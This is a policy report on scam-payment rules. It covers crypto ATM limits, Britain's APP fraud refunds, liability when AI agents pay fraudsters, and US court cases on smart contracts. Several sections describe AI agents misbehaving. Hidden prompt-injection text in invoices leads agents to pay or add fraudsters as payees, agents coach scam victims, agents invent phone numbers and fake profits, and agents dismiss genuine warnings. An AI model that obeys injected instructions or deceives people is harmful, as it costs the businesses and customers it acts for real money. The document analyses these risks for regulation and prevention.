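Governments have intervened in two ways at the payment, the last point at which anyone can stop a scam. Australia and most American states limit how much cash people can put into crypto cash machines, which scammers use to collect money from victims. These limits reduce what one victim can lose. Britain makes banks refund people who send money to a scammer by bank transfer, which moves the loss to companies that can block later payments.

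### How victims reach a crypto cash machine

A crypto cash machine takes banknotes and sends cryptocurrency to whatever wallet address the customer enters. AARP's *Cracking Down on Crypto ATM Fraud* describes how a credit union customer in Wisconsin came to use one in March 2025. A message on the customer's computer warned of a security breach and gave a number to call. The man who answered said the customer's account was about to pay a Chinese pornography site. He told the customer to prevent the loss by withdrawing the same amount in cash and putting it into a machine at a nearby petrol station.

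Other callers pose as a bank, a government agency or a utility and claim that the victim owes back taxes or is about to lose service, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Mayes, Better Business Bureau Warn Arizonans About Crypto ATM Scams*). Using cash helps the scammer avoid the bank, which can question a transfer to a stranger but cannot see where a customer takes withdrawn cash.

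Wisconsin Public Radio reports that nearly 11,000 Americans complained about scams involving crypto cash machines in 2024, 99% more than the year before. They lost $246.7 million, an average of more than $22,000 each, and people over 60 lost most of it. The total is less than 3% of the $9.3 billion in crypto losses Americans reported that year, so even a rule that stopped every cash machine scam would leave most crypto fraud untouched.

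The share of legitimate business at crypto cash machines is disputed. The District of Columbia sued the operator Athena Bitcoin, alleging that scams accounted for 93% of deposits at its machines, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Kris Mayes Issues Cryptocurrency ATM Scam Alert*. New Zealand's cabinet agreed in principle in June 2025 to ban the machines, but dropped the plan a year later after officials found legitimate uses, including by people who rely on cash. The New Zealand Government's *Crypto ATMs to get guardrails, not the guillotine* (2026) says ministers will instead take powers to limit cash payments for crypto, or to prohibit them for high-risk assets if clear evidence of harm emerges.

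### Caps, refund duties and bans

Australia had 23 crypto cash machines in 2019 and more than 1,800 in 2024, according to Shepparton News. Customers made about 150,000 transactions a year, worth A$275 million, and 99% of them were cash deposits to buy crypto. In mid-2025 AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, limited cash deposits and withdrawals to A$5,000. It also required scam warnings, closer checks on customers and better monitoring of transactions.

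The average transaction was about A$1,800, so the cap does not affect most customers. It is meant to limit losses like those of one victim, who had lost more than A$200,000 when police found them during a national operation against misuse of the machines. Losing that much under the cap would have taken at least 40 deposits. AUSTRAC's *Victims, mules and offenders among 90 crypto ATM users* describes the operation, in which police also found people who moved stolen money for others.

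The agency's powers over operators may have mattered as much as the cap. AUSTRAC's *Cracking down on crypto crime* reports that the agency refused to renew one operator's registration, a second operator gave up its registration, and a third paused its business. The agency promised to keep reviewing how effective the new conditions are. These early results concern operators and suspects, and do not show whether victims lost less.

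American states have gone further by making operators refund victims. By October 2026 more than two-thirds of the states had laws limiting transactions at the machines, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *New Law Seeks to Protect Against Crypto ATM Fraud Schemes*. A few have banned the machines or deposits into them.

| State | Main rule | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $2,000 a day for new customers and $10,500 for existing ones; full refunds for new customers who report within 30 days | 35 victims recovered $171,332 |
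| Illinois | Full refunds for new customers | Operators refunded $750,207 after 453 requests |
| Iowa | $1,000 a day; refunds for customers who report within 90 days | – |
| Wisconsin | $1,000 a day; refunds in fraud cases | Fewer scam complaints |
| Hawaii | No cash deposits | In force only since 2026 |
| Minnesota | Full ban | Operators must remove all machines by the end of 2026 |

A daily limit also slows the scam down. Michael Gavigan, a lawyer at Wisconsin's financial regulator, told Wisconsin Public Radio that a victim who has to go back "day after day after day" gets several chances to realise what is happening. At $1,000 a day, a victim would need 23 visits to lose the average amount in the 2024 complaints. A relative, a shop assistant or a bank cashier could intervene before the last one.

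A daily limit has less effect if the scammer stays on the phone with the victim. In a press release that Isabel Miller republished in *Question of the day* (2026), the Illinois regulator says that scammers often coach victims past the machines' safeguards. Coaching a victim through 23 visits used to take weeks of someone's time. An AI agent could do it for a few dollars, so a daily limit will deter scammers less than before, although victims will still have as many chances to notice the scam.

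Some of the rules also protect victims less when a scam runs for longer. In Arizona, a victim who has used the machine long enough to count as an existing customer can deposit five times as much each day as a new customer. The state's full refunds are for new customers, according to *Attorney General Mayes Announces New Protections Against Bitcoin ATM Scams*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office. The reporting deadlines of 30 and 90 days work much better for victims of a fake bank call, who may recognise the scam within hours, than for victims of romance-baiting, which can go on for months.

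### What the machine rules have achieved

Refunds so far are small. The Illinois regulator reports an average of $1,656, but it divides the total by all 453 requests, so if operators refused some, the successful victims received more on average. Arizona's average is nearly $4,900, based on figures in the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Helps Nearly Three Dozen Crypto ATM Scam Victims*. Both are far below the $22,000 loss reported in the average complaint for 2024. The caps may have reduced what each victim loses, but it is also possible that the people who lose most keep paying until they no longer qualify as new customers.

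Operators cannot reverse crypto transfers, so a refund duty helps victims only if the operator can pay from its own funds. Bitcoin Depot, the largest operator in North America, filed for bankruptcy in May 2026. 650 KENI's *North America's Largest Bitcoin ATM Operator Files For Bankruptcy* (2026) links its troubles to wider pressure on the industry, including bans in Tennessee and Indiana.

Wisconsin chose limits instead of a ban, and *Crypto ATM scams have wreaked havoc in Wisconsin* (Szczap, 2026) reports that police and regulators already see a positive effect. PBS Wisconsin's *How much is Wisconsin's crypto ATM law limiting scams?* says that complaints about scams at the machines have fallen. These complaints would fall if the rules worked, but also if scammers had told the same victims to send a bank transfer or buy crypto online. To tell the difference, a state would have to count older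 residents' losses by every payment method.

The bans will not settle the question soon. Minnesota's took effect on 1 August 2026, after residents had reported losing nearly $1 million, according to Cirrone (2026), in *Minnesota's ban on crypto ATMs goes into effect*. Hawaii, with about a quarter of Minnesota's population, reported $3.85 million in losses to the FBI in a year, according to Maui Now's *New law protects consumers from cryptocurrency kiosk/ATM fraud* (2026). The two figures almost certainly count different things, so comparing the states would require a single source such as the FBI's complaints. Because states adopted their rules at different times, researchers could compare losses in states that had acted with losses in those that had not yet acted.

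### Britain's refund rule

Britain has much better data on its refunds for authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Before October 2024, refunds depended mainly on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed it returned 68% of the money their customers lost, while other payment firms returned 17%. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* mentions earlier complaints that customers faced a refund "lottery".

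Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. They can deduct an excess of up to £100. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half of the refund. The rule protects individuals, charities and microenterprises (very small businesses). A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring clear warnings, but not if a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to resist the scam.

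Requiring the receiving firm to pay a share was the bigger change. Previously, the bank where a scammer held an account usually paid nothing, even if it had missed obvious signs that the account was collecting stolen money.

The rule covers transfers in pounds through two British payment systems. It excludes payments to crypto exchanges and to other countries, and generally excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts. These exclusions leave out a common route in romance-baiting, in which the victim sends pounds to an exchange account in their own name, buys coins there and sends them to the scammer. The bank transfer reaches the right person, and the loss occurs afterwards on the blockchain. For crypto cash machines, American states have instead placed the refund duty on the company that sells the crypto.

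### How banks responded and what happened to losses

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, used data from 23 firms that handle 95% of these payments. Firms told the evaluators they had added payment holds, customer warnings, specialist fraud teams and closer monitoring of incoming money, partly because of the refund rule. Preventing fraud and handling claims cost the industry an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Total refunds did not rise, because firms repaid a larger share of a smaller loss.

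| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of APP scams | 2023 average | First year | −21% (£73 million a year) |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 | −12% |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 | −36% |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% | +11 points |
| Losses on payments abroad, per year | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) | +£39 million |
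| Losses on payments to crypto exchanges, per year | About £59 million (2023) | About £153 million (2025) | +£94 million |

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. Frontier Economics looked at which firms improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms with an unusually bad year often improve the next year anyway, which would produce some of the same pattern. But before the rule, the worst firms' rates were 25 to 40 times those of the best, too large a gap to be mostly bad luck. The worst firms also had the most to lose from the new liability.

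The evaluators concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the rule. It also says firms now refund 97% of claims within the rule's scope. The 65% in the table is lower because it covers nearly all the money victims lost to APP scams, including payments the rule leaves out.

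The estimate is weakest for investment scams, which matter most for crypto fraud. To keep the comparison consistent, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, but one claims firm's cases suggest that investment victims take up to 18 months on average to report. Many of them would also miss the rule's 13-month deadline for notifying the bank. The claims firm's clients may not be typical, but a fixed deadline is poorly suited to long scams.

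### Scams that moved outside the rule

Losses on payments abroad, which the rule does not cover, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 after several stable years. Most people the evaluators interviewed believed that scammers had changed tactics and that at least some fraud had moved. Even if the rule had caused the entire £39 million increase, that would offset only about half of the £73 million fall in domestic losses.

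Payments to crypto exchanges are harder to interpret. They had been growing since the spring of 2023, before the regulator finalised the rule, and crypto fraud also grew in other countries. Total scam losses include most of these payments but still fell by £73 million, so losses from other domestic scams must have fallen by more than that. The rise in losses where banks did not have to pay refunds, alongside the fall where they did, could mean that scammers moved to crypto. It could also mean that the rule prevented fraud while crypto scams grew for unrelated reasons.

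The rule's net benefit looks smaller once displacement is included. Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole increase in payments abroad, and slow-to-report scams fell as much as the others, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. That calculation assumes fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. Fraud would probably have risen, so the true benefit is likely to be larger.

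### Whether refunds make customers careless

Two problems that critics predicted before the rule began have not happened on a scale that shows in the data. The critics expected people to take fewer precautions if the bank covered their losses, and some to invent scams to claim refunds. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been careless, and 0.5% because the customer was part of the fraud. Victims made around 46,000 claims in the first three months, down from a quarterly average of 56,000 before the rule, according to Vixio's *UK's Payment Systems Regulator Hails Promising Start*.

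The comparison of claims makes the rule look better than it should, because the 46,000 excludes scams that took place before the rule began, while the 56,000 includes scams of any date. The rejection rates are also imperfect evidence. Banks told the evaluators that the carelessness standard was hard to apply, even to customers they thought had been reckless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it.

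Only 24% of customers knew about the rule in a January 2025 survey, so most cannot yet have changed their behaviour because of it. The objection could become more serious as more people learn about the rule. But the effect will probably stay small, because scam victims usually believe they are paying a shop, an investment platform or a friend, and a refund that covers only fraud gives them little reason to be careless with a payment they think is genuine.

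Another problem is clearer in the data. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value purchase and advance-fee scams, which cheap AI conversation makes profitable. A firm that applies the full £100 excess refunds nothing on a £30 delivery fee, so stopping the payment saves neither bank a refund.

### An agent that pays a false invoice

In RUSI's example, hidden text in an invoice makes a microbusiness's AI agent pay a fraudster. Suppose the invoice is for £950, just under the agent's £1,000 limit, and the owner discovers the fraud a week later and asks the bank for a refund.

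The owner could first claim a refund under the rule on unauthorised payments, under which banks refund promptly. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance without approving each payment. The bank can therefore argue that the owner agreed to this payment by giving the agent power to settle invoices. The owner can answer that the agreement covered paying a supplier, not the recipient named in a hidden instruction.

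The answer may depend on how the owner set up the agent. An owner who limited it to paying existing suppliers using verified bank details has a good argument that the payment exceeded its authority, but that argument is much weaker if the owner let the agent choose recipients. RUSI points out that the rules do not settle which kind of consent a customer gives when setting up an agent.

If the payment counts as authorised, the owner can turn to the refund rule for APP fraud. The business is small enough to be covered, and the money went by domestic bank transfer to an account the fraudster controlled, as the rule requires. But the rule defines an APP scam as one in which the fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into making the transfer. This payment may not meet that definition, because the owner never saw the invoice and only software read the false instruction.

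The owner might argue that the fraudster deceived the business through its agent, much as a forged letter can deceive a firm through the clerk who opens the post. The bank might reply that a clerk is a person with beliefs, and that the rule's wording requires such a person. Whether anyone can commit the crime of fraud against a program is a separate question. In the refund dispute, the owner could lose on both authorisation and deception, since a bank can consistently maintain that the owner authorised the payment and that nobody deceived the owner.

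If the APP rule did apply, the owner would get back between £850 and £950, with the two banks sharing the cost. The owner's £950 loss matters less than the effect on the fraudster's bank. That bank would owe nothing for an account that collected money from hundreds of agents, but half the refunds if the same account had collected it from hundreds of people. Evidence from British banks suggests that this liability was one of the main reasons they began to check incoming payments more closely.

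Customers have a duty to heed warnings, but British rules do not specify whether an agent's failure to heed one counts as the customer's own carelessness. A warning on a banking screen is meant to make a person stop, whereas an agent might process it like any other text. In Squire's simulated sales, some AI buyers dismissed genuine fraud warnings as suspected prompt injections.

The refund rule covers only the two bank payment systems, so it would not apply to an agent's stablecoin payments. The agent's owner would depend on whatever limits the wallet software enforced and on the issuer freezing the tokens in time.

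### Copies of Russell & Bromley in ChatGPT

Fraudsters set up fake Russell & Bromley shops to catch people still searching for the retailer after it went into administration in January 2026 and its buyer, Next, took down the separate website. The shops appeared in ChatGPT's answers, and the scam did not require an AI agent that could make payments.

A shopper who follows the link and pays by bank transfer should be able to use the APP rule, because the fake shop deceived a person, even though ChatGPT supplied the address. The shopper may not recover much, though, since a bank that applies the full excess returns only £50 on a £150 pair of shoes. Firms that had not signed the old voluntary code applied an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for firms that had.

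An agent that found the shop and paid without asking would leave the shopper in the same position as the owner of the invoice agent. Such purchases are still uncommon, but the British department store John Lewis said that AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Fake shops also copy brands other than the failed one. Ramsey (2026), in *Beware sneaky copycat shopping websites*, describes how one advertisement for a false Marks & Spencer site led to a network of scam shops.

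### Limits, approved payees and liability for agents

Banks and payment companies have mostly proposed letting customers restrict what an agent can do. In April 2025 Visa said customers using its Intelligent Commerce programme would set spending limits and conditions for their agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced the same month, gives an agent a substitute for the real card number. *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reports that experts want safeguards, limits and human oversight for agents that move money.

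Experience with cash machines suggests that a limit on each payment is not enough. Suppose a fraudster sends the microbusiness four false £950 invoices every weekday, all containing hidden instructions, and the owner checks the accounts on Friday evening.

| Control | Lost by Friday |
|---|---|
| £1,000 limit on each payment | £19,000 |
| £1,000 limit on each payment and £2,000 limit on each day | £9,500 |
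| Owner must approve any new bank details | Nothing, unless the owner approves |

A daily limit halves the loss in this example. It also gives a person at a cash machine time to think, but an agent will repeat its mistake every day until someone checks on it. With an agent, the delay helps only if the owner receives an alert and reads it.

A list of approved payees gives stronger protection, provided the bank keeps it. If the agent can edit the list, a fraudster can use hidden text to get the agent to add him. Britain's banks already offer a name check, Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a payer enters with the name on the account. A prompt injection could defeat this check by giving the fraudster's account name along with the number, unless the bank compared the name with the existing record for the supplier.

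Requiring the owner to approve new bank details also helps with the refund. If the false invoice fools the owner too, the fraudster has deceived a person, and the claim fits the APP rule much better. The drawback is that the owner is interrupted whenever a genuine supplier changes its bank. This is a bigger problem for shopping, because customers often send an agent to look for shoes in order to find a seller they haven't used before. The agent could still find the shop and leave the purchase to the customer, but that would be much less convenient.

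Who should bear the remaining losses is unsettled. RUSI reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned in October 2026 about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". A bank could say that customers who give an outside agent access to their account accept the consequences. Customers can choose the agent and set its limits, but they have little way to judge how well it resists hidden instructions.

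Extending the APP rule to agents would require only a few words, such as a definition of "consumer" that includes software acting for one. It would keep the pressure on the receiving bank, which plays the same part in the fraud whether a person or an agent sends the money. The objection about carelessness would be stronger for agents than for people. A business chooses its agent and sets its limits in advance, without a fraudster misleading it, and a guaranteed refund would weaken its reason to pay for a better model. In simulated scams run by Ren and colleagues, weaker models lost money far more often, which suggests that this choice matters. One solution could be to refund only businesses that had kept a list of approved payees at their bank.

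Banks would also have to refund losses from attacks they cannot see. The bank receives an instruction to send £950, while the agent's supplier handles the invoice with the hidden text. If only banks are liable, the supplier has less reason to make the agent resist such text. British banks already make a similar complaint about social media and phone companies, which pay nothing towards refunds even though many scams begin on their services.

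The Payment Systems Regulator wants a "step-change" from technology and phone companies, and planned to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. It also planned to consult on applying the refund rule more consistently. Banks already disagree about how careless a person has been, and they are likely to disagree even more when judging an agent.

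## Court cases about software that acts by itself

When a bank and a customer argue over an agent's payment, they disagree about who is responsible for what software does and whether anyone can deceive it. American courts have considered both issues in cases about smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically when someone sends them a transaction. The cases over Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash concern responsibility, and those over Mango Markets and the Peraire-Bueno brothers concern deception.

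### Ooki DAO and the lawsuit in a chat box

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, a company whose smart contracts let anyone borrow money to bet on crypto prices. American law allows only registered firms to offer such bets to the public, and those firms must verify their customers' identities. In August 2021 the founders handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members hold tokens and vote on changes to the software. They told members that the company would then be unable to comply if regulators demanded it. The group later renamed itself Ooki DAO.

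In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO on the same day. It classed the DAO as an unincorporated association, the legal category for groups, such as clubs, that act together without forming a company. It counted everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member. The DAO had no office or director to receive legal papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Crypto groups objected to this method, but Judge William Orrick accepted it, partly because people on the forum were already discussing the lawsuit. He also had the CFTC serve the two founders, who held tokens.

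Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. Judge Orrick ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and close its website. In a default, the judge takes the complaint's factual claims as true, so no opponent tested the CFTC's account of who belonged to the DAO. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that this account made people liable simply for voting. Token holders could stop voting to avoid liability, which would leave the software with less oversight.

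Members may also owe money to victims. In November 2021, thieves tricked one of the software's developers and took about $55 million from its users. Some users sued, and in 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let the case proceed on the theory that the token holders were partners in an ordinary partnership, where each partner can be liable for all of the group's debts. The founders had tried to escape regulation by spreading control among the token holders, but the token holders could still change the software, so the courts had someone to hold responsible.

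### Tornado Cash, which nobody could change

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where crypto came from. Users deposit a standard amount into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address by supplying a cryptographic proof that shows they made one of the deposits but not which one. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to alter the main pools, in a procedure that involved more than 1,000 volunteers.

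The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the crypto mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including hundreds of millions stolen by North Korean hackers, but $7 billion was roughly its entire volume, including transactions by honest users. Six users sued, with funding from the crypto exchange Coinbase.

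In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of users of the crypto mixer Tornado Cash who had challenged the US sanctions on it. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or group has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. The mixer's pools ran on software that nobody could change, so nobody could be kept out of them, and North Korean hackers could go on using them even under the sanctions. The court accepted that criminals were misusing the mixer but said that Congress would have to change the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

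The ruling protected the unchangeable code but not the people who built a business around it. Prosecutors in New York had charged Roman Storm, one of the developers, over the parts that people still ran, including the website most customers used, a network of intermediaries that submitted withdrawals for a fee, and a token from which the founders profited. Storm argued that he could not have been transmitting customers' money because he never held it. Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled that a business can transmit money without controlling it.

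In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. Prosecutors had narrowed the licensing charge before the trial, so a conviction required the jury to find that Storm knew the business was moving criminal money. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges.

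Shortly after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. That policy would protect a programmer who publishes a tool and leaves it alone, but it is less clear whether it would protect one who earns money from the tool and learns that thieves are among its biggest customers.

Disputes over whether software acted by itself seldom arise when one person runs the whole service. Roman Sterlingov operated Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer that took customers' coins and sent back different ones. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld his conviction because the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer was reliable enough. Once investigators had shown that Sterlingov was the operator, nobody could claim that the software acted by itself.

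### Mango Markets and a loan against an inflated price

Mango Markets was a trading platform run by smart contracts, where customers could borrow crypto against their holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, which raised its price more than tenfold within about half an hour. One of his accounts showed a huge profit, and the software let him borrow about $110 million against it. The price then collapsed, leaving the collateral almost worthless.

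Eisenberg publicly admitted what he had done but said it was legal because he had used the platform as its code allowed. He returned $67 million under a settlement with the DAO that governed Mango, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, and so kept more than $40 million. The settlement did not bind prosecutors. In April 2024 a jury in Manhattan convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation.

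Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions in May 2025. The two commodities charges failed because prosecutors must try a crime in a district where part of it took place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little connecting the trades to Manhattan.

The wire fraud charge failed because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, and this reason matters more to AI agents. A material misrepresentation is a false statement, made in words or implied by conduct, that could influence the victim's decision. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg, by using the "borrow" function, had implied that he would repay and that his collateral was genuine. The judge found that Mango had no terms of use, no rule against manipulating prices and no requirement to repay, so Eisenberg had not made a false promise by using the function.

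The argument that the code allowed a trade has limits. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge considered Mango's software relevant only to activity on Mango. He assessed the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, where other people were trading. The manipulation charge might therefore have survived if prosecutors had chosen a better court.

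DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that the government appealed in 2026, arguing that the judge had "ignored critical evidence" and that the decision would upset the traditional understanding of fraud. Eisenberg had been sentenced to four years in prison for an unrelated offence involving child exploitation material.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers and the trading bots

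Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from trading bots in April 2023. Ethereum records transactions in groups called blocks, about one every 12 seconds, and the order within a block affects the prices people pay. Some bots look for a large pending purchase, buy the same token just before it, and sell just after. The customer pays a higher price and the bot keeps the difference. The bot makes money only if the three transactions stay in that order.

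Validators are the computers that add blocks to the chain. Most use software called MEV-Boost to get ready-made blocks from specialists. An intermediary called a relay hides each block's contents until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it, so that the validator cannot copy or rearrange the trades.

The brothers ran their own validators. They placed orders to buy little-traded tokens as bait, and the bots spent millions buying the same tokens first. When it was the brothers' turn to publish a block, they sent the relay an invalid signature, and a bug made the relay reveal the block's contents anyway. They replaced their buy orders with sales, so they received the bots' money and the bots were left with tokens almost nobody wanted.

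Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and three conspiracy offences. According to DL News, the prosecutors alleged two deceptions, the change from a purchase to a sale and the invalid signature. Patrick Looby, James's lawyer, replied that nothing in the bait transactions "made a promise about that relative order". Prosecutors also argued that a validator implicitly promises to follow Ethereum's rules. The advocacy group Coin Center opposed this theory in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory*. Its executive director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, feared that the government could use the theory to impose its own code of conduct on validators.

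The jury deadlocked in November 2025, and the judge declared a mistrial. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found no material misrepresentation and noted that the trades were not on a regulated market whose rules forbade such conduct. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and comparing the case with Eisenberg's. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed uncharged crimes.

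The brothers did send false data, but Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, reports that the falsified fields had no effect on how the relay behaved. The relay would have revealed the block because of its bug, whatever those fields contained.

A 1977 Supreme Court decision bars prosecutors from appealing when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would mean retrying someone who had been acquitted. They can appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury convicted him, and a higher court could restore that verdict without a new trial. The appeal could therefore decide how much of the reasoning in both cases still holds in New York's federal courts.

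Neither judge ruled that software can never be defrauded, or that anyone may take the money held by a badly written program. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering after he drained a crypto exchange. Prosecutors said he had exploited bugs in its software. According to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*, his lawyers disputed who had done it, telling the jury that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". This defence may be more useful to people whose agents steal for them, since an agent can act without anyone typing commands.

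### Whether a fraudster can deceive an agent

An AI agent is easier to lie to, in the legal sense, than a smart contract. Mango's software compared the numbers it received with other numbers, while an agent that pays invoices receives statements in ordinary language, such as who sent the bill and what it is for. A forged supplier invoice contains a false claim that could influence the agent, and the business behind the agent loses money. A supplier and its customer also have a contract, whereas Mango lacked rules.

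Prompt injection complicates fraud cases because a hidden instruction to send money to a certain account is a command, which is neither true nor false. If the invoice containing the command also impersonates a real supplier, prosecutors can rely on the impersonation. But the defence could borrow from the Peraire-Bueno case and argue that the false name had no effect because the agent obeyed the command without considering it.

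That defence should usually fail, because a false statement only has to be capable of influencing the decision, and an agent that pays bills would normally check who sent them. The defence would be stronger if someone hid the command on an otherwise truthful web page. Prosecutors might then do better with computer misuse laws, which depend on whether someone had permission to use a system in that way. It is an open question whether text that an agent was free to read can amount to unauthorised access.

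English criminal law avoids part of this problem. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a device "with or without human intervention". A fraudster who sends a false invoice to a British company's agent can therefore commit fraud even if no employee reads it. This helps the police more than the business, because the bank refund rule's definition still refers to deceiving a consumer.

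The agent's records would help in either country. Prosecutors had to reconstruct what the relay did with the brothers' data from its code. An agent may keep a log of the text it read and the steps it took, though this is imperfect evidence because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its decision. Prosecutors could also run the same agent on the invoice with and without the name of the supplier being impersonated. If it paid 95 times in 100 with the name and 20 times in 100 without it, the name clearly affected its decision to pay.

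### How an agent differs from abandoned code

An agent that scams people is much less like Tornado Cash. It usually has an operator who gives it a task, a provider that runs the model, and an account holder who pays for the service. A court can order any of these people or companies to stop. An operator can run an open-weight model without a provider, but the agent still needs a computer and someone to pay for it.

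Smart contracts can keep running after their makers are gone because users pay the fees for running them and thousands of computers around the world hold copies. An AI agent stops when its computing bill goes unpaid, but $100 could keep one running for a long time, since it would pay for more than 6,600 conversations at Squire's prices.

An agent that collects payments in its own wallet could spend the proceeds on more computing. If police arrested the operator, the scam might continue until the money ran out or the hosting company closed the account. Such a scam is the closest an AI agent comes to Tornado Cash, but the appeals court's reasoning would not protect it, because somebody owns the server and the coins in the wallet are property. The government could sanction the wallet, and a stablecoin issuer could freeze its tokens.

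The Ooki case is a better guide when several people share control. Suppose 500 investors own tokens in an agent that trades crypto and vote on its instructions, and the agent starts reporting fake profits to attract customers. Under the CFTC's theory, the investors who voted could be members of an association that broke the law. The chat box precedent would help a regulator serve the lawsuit through the agent's website, but if the agent answers the chat, no person might see it. Orrick had evidence that people on the DAO's forum knew about the suit, and a court would probably want similar evidence here.

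Both cases also give developers an incentive to give up control. The Ooki token holders lost their case after keeping a vote, while Tornado Cash's pools escaped sanctions because the developers had locked the pools against changes. A developer who wants to avoid responsibility for an agent might therefore release it with no way to change or stop it, which would make it more dangerous. Storm's conviction reduces that incentive because it shows that giving up control of the code does not protect someone who keeps running and profiting from the service around it.

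### When the agent chooses the lie

American prosecutors who find an agent's operator must still show that the defendant intended to defraud. An agent can produce a false statement that nobody asked for, as when models in Squire's simulated furniture sales made up phone numbers.

The law generally treats software as a tool of the person using it. This works well when the person planned the fraud, since a scammer who uses an agent is as guilty as one who writes letters, but less well when the user wanted an honest sale. The table shows how the evidence might differ if three people used the same agent and it invented the same phone number for each.

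| The operator's conduct | Evidence of intent to defraud |
|---|---|
| Has no furniture and keeps every delivery fee | Strong, because the pattern of missing deliveries shows the plan, whoever composed the lie |
| Has the furniture and delivers it | Very weak, and the buyer may have lost nothing |
| Delivers to some buyers and ignores complaints about the agent's lies | Disputed, because prosecutors must show what the operator knew or avoided finding out |

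The first operator is a familiar kind of criminal, as most romance-baiting gangs would be. They run a fake trading site and launder the money, which proves their intent even if they never read the agent's messages. Intent is hardest to prove for businesses like the third, which profit from an agent's exaggerations without ordering them.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A manager who receives 50 complaints about invented discounts and switches off the agent's logs might meet that test. A manager who never thought to look would not, even if the logs recorded every lie. Even when a model's reasoning identifies a possible scam, as it sometimes did in Squire's tests, the operator may not have known about it.

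Companies could reduce their criminal liability by replacing staff with agents. Under American law, a company can be guilty of a crime its employee commits on the job if the employee meant to benefit the company at least in part. When a salesperson knowingly lies to a customer, a court can attribute that intent to the employer. An agent has no intent that the law recognises, so a company whose agent tells the same lie might avoid conviction.

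When software acts by itself, a court can consider what the person who set it up knew and believed. Singapore's highest court did this in 2020, in a case between the exchange Quoine and the trading firm B2C2. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled the trades. Quoine argued that B2C2 had knowingly profited from a mistake. The court found that the programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program, and ruled for B2C2.

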